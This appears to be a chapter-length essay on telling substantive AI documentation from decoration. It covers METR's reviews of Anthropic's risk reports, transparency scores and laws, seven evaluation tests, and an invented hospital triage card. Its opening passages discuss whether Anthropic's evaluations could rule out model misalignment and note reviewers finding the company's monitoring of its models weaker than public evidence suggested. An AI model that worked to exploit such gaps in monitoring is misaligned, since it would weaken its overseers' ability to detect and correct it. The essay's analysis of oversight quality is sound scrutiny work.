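Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A finding of "low risk" is weak evidence of safety if the same methods would often produce it for dangerous models. For example, if a company's methods hypothetically produced that finding for 95% of safe models and 70% of dangerous ones, it would multiply the odds that a model is safe by only 0.95/0.70, or about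 1.4, regardless of how long the report was.

METR worked from the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one. Those examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This didn't overturn their overall view, presumably because that view didn't depend much on the monitoring. But without the examples, readers of the public version couldn't reach the same judgement about the monitoring, since nothing they could see was necessarily false.

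METR describes the review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers relied on the report alone, without access to Anthropic's models or staff records. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it. According to METR, Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers clarified some wording after Anthropic's comments but didn't change any conclusions.

In November, METR reviewed the section on automated AI research with much more access, including extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

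One sentence in the public report shows how a true statement can mislead. Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which partly defends the public wording, but a reader could still easily have imagined a figure such as 1.3.

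METR's companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern for a company that fears a race. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what it had to leave out. The October review was unredacted but based on little access. METR had a lot of access for the November work, but the public has to take much of it on trust. Relying on METR's reputation is sensible only as long as METR is willing to publish bad news.

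In May, METR (2026) found that the automated research section of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. An outside review can therefore improve a document as well as assess it.

### Transparency scores and legal requirements

Anthropic published enough information for METR to criticise, but other companies publish less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. In the 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and what happens once people start using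 their models.

Part of the fall may come from changes in the index, which added indicators and assessed companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The index measures disclosure, not quality, so a developer can earn a point for describing a weak test. IBM's score is not evidence that its models are more accurate or safer than anyone else's. A company that printed the score next to its product would be using a useful measure of openness as a superficial credibility signal.

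California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, makes some disclosures compulsory for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release such a model, they must publish its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The largest developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

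A "catastrophic" incident here is roughly one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so a developer can comply fully without publishing anything about how often its model gets tenancy law wrong.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories fill in a standard documentation form that, according to Chae and colleagues, covers training data and its origins, abilities and limits, copyright, and intended uses and restrictions. For the most powerful models, they also send regulators a report on serious risks and how they have reduced them. Most of this goes to regulators and to companies that build on the models, which Knowles and Richards would probably approve of, since they want documentation to serve people who can interpret it. The public may see only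 a summary, so the tenant still has only what the company chooses to show her.

Chae and colleagues note that developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence generally don't have to document it for companies that build on it, unless the model poses systemic risks. EU law presumes such risks when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Many models on Hugging Face therefore fall outside both sets of rules, and whoever uploads them decides what to document.

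Outside checks of the largest AI developers may soon become more common, because leading companies have promised the White House that they will bring in auditors in December 2026. If the companies choose and pay these auditors, the auditors will face the same conflict of interest as TRUSTe.

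## Tests that separate substantive documentation from decoration

Auditors will never examine most AI documents, so buyers, journalists and ordinary users often have to judge them on their own. They can ask seven questions about any line, chart or logo in a document.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Replacement | Would trust fall if someone swapped it for unrelated content that looked the same? |
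| Prediction | Does it help readers foresee the system's outputs and errors? |
| Connection | Is it about this version of the system and this use? |
| Comparison | Do the figures come with a baseline, a sample and a margin of error? |
| Checkability | Can someone verify it at a reasonable cost? |
| Sensitivity | Would it read differently if the system were bad? |
| Independence | Who gains if readers believe it? |

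Researchers have published close versions of three of the seven tests: prediction, comparison and checkability. The other four combine ideas from work on placebic explanations, trust and certification. A line of documentation is worth including if it helps readers predict what the system will do or gives them evidence that the system is good, even if it fails some of the tests.

### Replacement

This test extends placebic baselines from single explanations to whole documents. It also follows from the way Wall and colleagues define trust junk, because content with no meaningful connection to a model should work equally well if someone swaps it for other unconnected content. If an experimenter compares readers of the real content, readers of unrelated content that looks the same and readers of neither, the share of the rise in trust that depends on the content is:

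share = (trust with real content − trust with swapped content) / (trust with real content − trust with neither)

The ratio for the relevant and random citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment is 0.268 / 0.394, or about 68%, but that figure is very uncertain.

The red boxes on Nourani and colleagues' photographs of cats and dogs pass the test, because students expected more mistakes when the boxes marked the background. The references in Li and Aral's experiment did badly, since trust hardly changed when the researchers replaced one of them with a bad link. Readers can also run the test in their heads. If a chart of rents in another city would have reassured the tenant just as much, the chart of local rents gives her no information about the system.

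The test shows how readers use the content, which can differ from its worth. Readers would probably trust a forged copy of a real safety certificate as much as the original, but the original is still good evidence.

### Prediction

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described two ways to test whether people understand a model well enough to predict its behavior. In forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they see an explanation, an input and the model's output, and say what would have to change to get a different output.

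Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned these ideas into a controlled experiment. Their counterfactual test was simpler, because people only had to predict the output for an altered input. They took four precautions:

1. They tested people on different cases from the ones they explained, because some explanations give away the output.
2. They first measured how well people could predict the model after seeing the same examples without explanations.
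3. They balanced cases the model got right with cases it got wrong.
4. They made people answer every question, so that an explanation covering only a few cases couldn't score well.

The third precaution is needed because, if a model is right 90% of the time, someone who always knows the right answer can predict 90% of its outputs without knowing anything about the model.

Hase and Bansal asked 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of models that judged whether film reviews were positive and whether people earned more than $50,000. The students made over 2,100 predictions. Without explanations, they were right 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes. Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly improved accuracy. One estimated how much each fact had influenced the output, and raised accuracy on incomes by 11 points (95% confidence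 interval roughly 2 to 20). The other compared each case with a similar known one, and raised accuracy on altered inputs by about 10 points (roughly 1 to 18). The researchers made 20 comparisons, so about one would have looked significant by chance even if no explanation worked.

The students also rated the explanations, but their ratings didn't appear to predict which explanations helped. This is another reason not to judge a document by whether readers say they like it.

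Newer studies apply the same idea to language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures how much better a model's answer to a changed question can be predicted with the model's explanation of its original answer than without it. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), people judge what answer, if any, an explanation implies for a new question. The score is how often the model gives the implied answer, leaving out questions for which the explanation implies none. A very vague explanation could therefore do well by implying almost nothing, so the test also needs to measure how many questions the explanation covers.

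Researchers can save money by using language models as the readers, but Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that these readers often solve the task themselves and change few predictions when they get an explanation. Without examples or explanations, they scored above 70% at predicting the model's answers on several datasets. Always giving the correct answer would have scored only 50%, so the readers must have shared at least 40% of the model's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7).

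The usual remedy is to replace category names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only revealed which label meant surgeon, and it beat every real explanation they tried. They recommend including such a deliberately useless explanation as a check, and using more cases that the model gets wrong.

A document can pass the prediction test by warning people about particular errors. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had to decide, without seeing a picture, whether an AI system had answered a question about it correctly. The researchers gave each explanation a quality score that combined the share of visual details a second model could confirm with how well the explanation ruled out other answers. Seeing the score made people 11.1 percentage points better at judging the answers. But the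 score didn't work everywhere. On questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs, it was slightly higher for GPT-4o's wrong answers than for its right ones, though that difference could be chance.

The sentence "this system can make mistakes" fails the prediction test because nobody can use it to predict which answers will be wrong. The test's weakness is that it measures only understanding, so a good description of a terrible system would pass.

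### Connection and comparison

The connection test also draws on Wall and colleagues' definition, and on Liao and Sundar's condition that a cue must reflect something relevant about the model. Documentation passes if the developer names the version she tested and confirms that customers are using the same one. A test on adults fails if a hospital plans to use the model on children.

Documentation can pass this test and still mislead. The charts in the bar-exam experiment showed real data about real candidates, and they still misled people. The test can also be too strict, since developers who update a system every week can't repeat every experiment for each update. They could reasonably report results for an older version if they also estimate how much the system has changed.

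McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, ask developers for that estimate. STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though most of the criteria would also suit other tests. It is also the most detailed source for the comparison test. Under its criteria, developers should state how many questions they used, how many times they ran the test and how uncertain the result is. They should also compare the score with a baseline, preferably the scores of human experts, and describe who those experts were and how much time they had.

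The 93.7% accuracy of the bar-exam model shows why a figure needs a baseline, and leading companies have left baselines out too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in spring 2025. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, though on one test the experts had answered a harder version. Readers of the original chart could see that Gemini had improved, but not that it had reached expert level.

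The format of a test can matter just as much. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology laboratory problem-solving test in which models had to pick one correct answer. The test's designers later recommended a harder version, in which models have to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The equal scores on the easier version suggested no progress, probably because it could no longer separate the two models.

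Complete statistics don't make a test good. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, so a company could satisfy every criterion while describing a badly flawed evaluation. Developers can also pick a weak baseline, but readers can notice this if developers have to report which baseline they used.

### Checkability

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. For example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to verify where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise is not enough to verify that a film review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible.

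Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In all five tasks where they judged that the explanations allowed verification, people working with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves when the results were already known, which may have influenced their decisions on borderline cases.

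Even an inaccurate AI can be useful if people can check its answers. In one of their examples, a person identifies 80% of images correctly and an AI only 10%, but she can always tell when the AI is right. If she accepts its correct answers and handles the rest herself, her expected accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects over-reliance. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but not in small or medium ones, because in the largest mazes following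 the line was much easier than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers made the explanation easier to follow or paid people more for correct answers.

The researchers conclude that people weigh the costs and benefits of checking, even if they don't do so consciously. In the simplest version of this reasoning, where checking always reveals an error, it is worth doing when:

chance of an error × harm from acting on it > cost of checking

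If the tenant thinks there is a 10% chance that her notice period is wrong, and the mistake would cost her $2,000, checking is worth up to $200 of her time and money. A link to the exact paragraph of the law might let her check in a few minutes, so it would pass the test. The statement "our lawyers have reviewed thousands of answers" would fail because it doesn't make her answer any easier to check.

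Publishing something doesn't mean people can check it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill makes this point in the British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency*, where transparency means only that content is in the public domain. People with little time or knowledge often can't find, understand or assess that content. A 186-page risk report may therefore be something METR can check but most of the public can't.

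This test's main weakness is that it favours claims that are easy to check, which are often trivial. It favours a company's address, which anyone can confirm, over the claim that a model won't cause a rare disaster, which nobody can confirm quickly. Some details are also too dangerous to publish. For those, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show the evidence to an outside body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement.

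### Sensitivity and independence

The sensitivity test is based on Jacovi and Miller's account of warranted trust. Measuring trust in better and worse versions of a model is often too resource-intensive, as Liao and Sundar admit, but a reader can ask which sentences the developer would have had to change if the system were dangerous. The developer could have kept "We take safety seriously" but would have had to remove "We found no case in which the model recommended a fatal dose in 5,000 attempts", unless they lied.

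STREAM includes a more formal version, in which developers should state which results would have changed their conclusion and whether they gave these conditions to a credible outsider before running the test. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skill. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded stated such conditions. METR had a similar concern about the methods behind Anthropic's risk report.

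A developer can defeat the sensitivity test by setting a threshold that any model would pass. Readers also see only one document, so they have to guess what the developer would have written about a worse system.

Independence matters because the author of a document usually profits from it. TRUSTe charged the websites it certified, which shows how this can make a certificate unreliable. An evaluator who earns the same fee whatever the result is more credible, as long as the developer can't hire someone more lenient next time. A developer's statement can also be credible if it harms her interests. If she admits that her model often misses a particular disease, she has little to gain from being believed.

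Still, a claim can be true even if the person making it benefits from it. Developers usually know more about their systems than anyone else, and an independent reviewer with a week and no access may know very little. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped write STREAM, so they had an interest in showing that it was useful. They reduced the risk of bias by publishing their reasons and inviting the three companies to object.

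### An invented card for a hospital triage model

Triage means deciding which patients a doctor should see first. The card below, the hospital and all the figures are invented. The card describes a model that marks people arriving at an emergency department as urgent or not urgent.

| Line on the invented card | Result |
|---|---|
| The crest of St Brannoc's Hospital | Fails replacement and connection: another hospital's crest would look just as good, and readers can't tell what this hospital did |
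| "94% accurate" | Fails comparison: no baseline, sample or margin of error |
| "Built on 14 peer-reviewed papers" | Fails connection: the papers are about deep learning in general |
| "Trained on 2.3 million patient records" | Fails prediction: readers don't know whether those patients resemble theirs |
| "Missed 9 of 15 cases of sepsis in patients over 80 without a fever. Always examine these patients." | Passes prediction, sensitivity and independence |
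| "Performs consistently for all patient groups" | Fails comparison and sensitivity: no figures, and a worse model could carry the same sentence |
| "Approved by our Clinical Safety Board" | Fails independence and sensitivity: the company chose the board, which may never have refused anything |
| "Report errors to the clinical safety lead, who publishes every report with a reply" | Passes checkability: readers can see what has gone wrong and whether anyone responded |

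The line about sepsis is the most useful on the card, even though it rests on only 15 patients and the true rate of missed cases could be anywhere from about 36% to 80%. A nurse who reads it knows when to ignore the model. The line also contradicts the claim that the model performs consistently for all groups, and a buyer should ask about that contradiction.

The number of training records can be useful to an expert, who might reject a model trained on only 500 patients. But a large number doesn't show that the model learned the right things, since bad models can be trained on many records too.

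The developer could rewrite the accuracy line like this:

> We tested version 3.2, which hospitals now use, on 2,000 adults who came to St Brannoc's in March. Of the 200 who needed urgent care, it missed 50 (25%, 95% confidence interval 19% to 31%). Nurses who judged the same patients without it missed 30 (15%, interval 10% to 20%). Version 3.2 wrongly marked 70 of the other 1,800 patients as urgent, and the nurses wrongly marked 150. The hospital's audit office holds the records and has repeated the count.

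The original figure of 94% accuracy was true, since the model made 120 mistakes in 2,000 cases. The nurses made 180 and were 91% accurate, so a buyer who saw only these two percentages would prefer the model. The new version shows that the model misses more of the patients who most need help than the nurses do.

A buyer can also use the new figures to decide how to deploy the model. Suppose the nurses judge each patient before seeing the model's verdict, and the hospital treats a patient as urgent if either the nurses or the model say so. The hospital would miss at most 30 of the 200 urgent patients, because the nurses caught the other 170. It would also rush between 150 and 220 people who could have waited. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how busy the department is.

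The approval line needs more than new wording, because the company first has to get an outside test:

> The regional health authority tested version 3.2 on 1,500 adults whose records we had never seen. It had announced in advance that it would refuse any model that missed more than 30% of urgent cases. Ours missed 27%. The authority has refused two of the six models it has tested, publishes all its reports and charges the same fee whatever the result. The approval doesn't cover children.

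Readers can now disagree with the authority. Someone who has seen the nurses' results may think that 30% is far too generous.

### Objections to the tests

A line that informs an expert can merely impress a layperson. A statistician will understand the confidence interval in the rewritten card, but a patient might think "95%" is the model's accuracy. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people's needs also depend on how much time they have, since someone at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have hours. The results of the tests therefore depend on the reader, and a developer should try them on the people who will use the document. For patients, the developer could put "it misses about one urgent patient in four" on the front page and the interval in an appendix.

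Once tests are public, developers will learn to pass them. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial compliance with STREAM by avoiding vague questions such as "Does it describe how the test was developed?" They preferred to ask whether a developer had described the experience of the people who wrote the test's questions. This helps, but a language model can easily write a convincing sentence about experienced question-writers. If the sentence is false, the developer has at least told a lie that someone might expose, rather than given a vague impression.

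The prediction test is probably the hardest to game. If outsiders choose the cases after the developer publishes the card, she can do well only by telling readers what the model does. The comparison test is easier to game, because a developer can run many tests and report only the ones with flattering results.

Public scrutiny may also make people less honest. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), discusses O'Neill's warning that people who know they are writing for the public may "massage the truth" or produce bland, uninformative reports. A developer who fears bad headlines might describe the problem with sepsis as "some variation in older patients". Private disclosure to a regulator can reduce that pressure, but the public then has to trust the regulator.

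Honest detail can overwhelm people too. A developer who applied STREAM to ten tests could have to answer well over 100 questions. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria, and they provide a three-page template, but few patients would read even that. Presentation also matters. In the maze experiments, people who saw the route drawn on the maze relied less on wrong answers than people who got the same route as written directions such as "left, up, right". Adding evidence can also backfire, as PaperTrail's users found it harder to work with than ordinary citations. The developer of the triage card could start by deleting the crest and the 14 papers, which would make the line about sepsis easier to find.

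The most serious objection to these tests is that a developer who follows them may lose sales to competitors who don't. A hospital comparing two triage models might reject the one whose developer admits that it misses a quarter of urgent cases, and buy a worse one described as "94% accurate". Honest documents can also make people too sceptical, as two-sided explanations seem to have done.

Buyers can change this more easily than developers can. If a hospital requires every seller to report missed urgent cases on the same set of patients, the honest developer no longer suffers for being the only one to publish a bad number. If a seller refuses, the hospital has good reason to suspect that the seller's figure is worse than 25%. Individual users can't set such conditions, so the tenant would need a regulator or a consumer group to set them for her.
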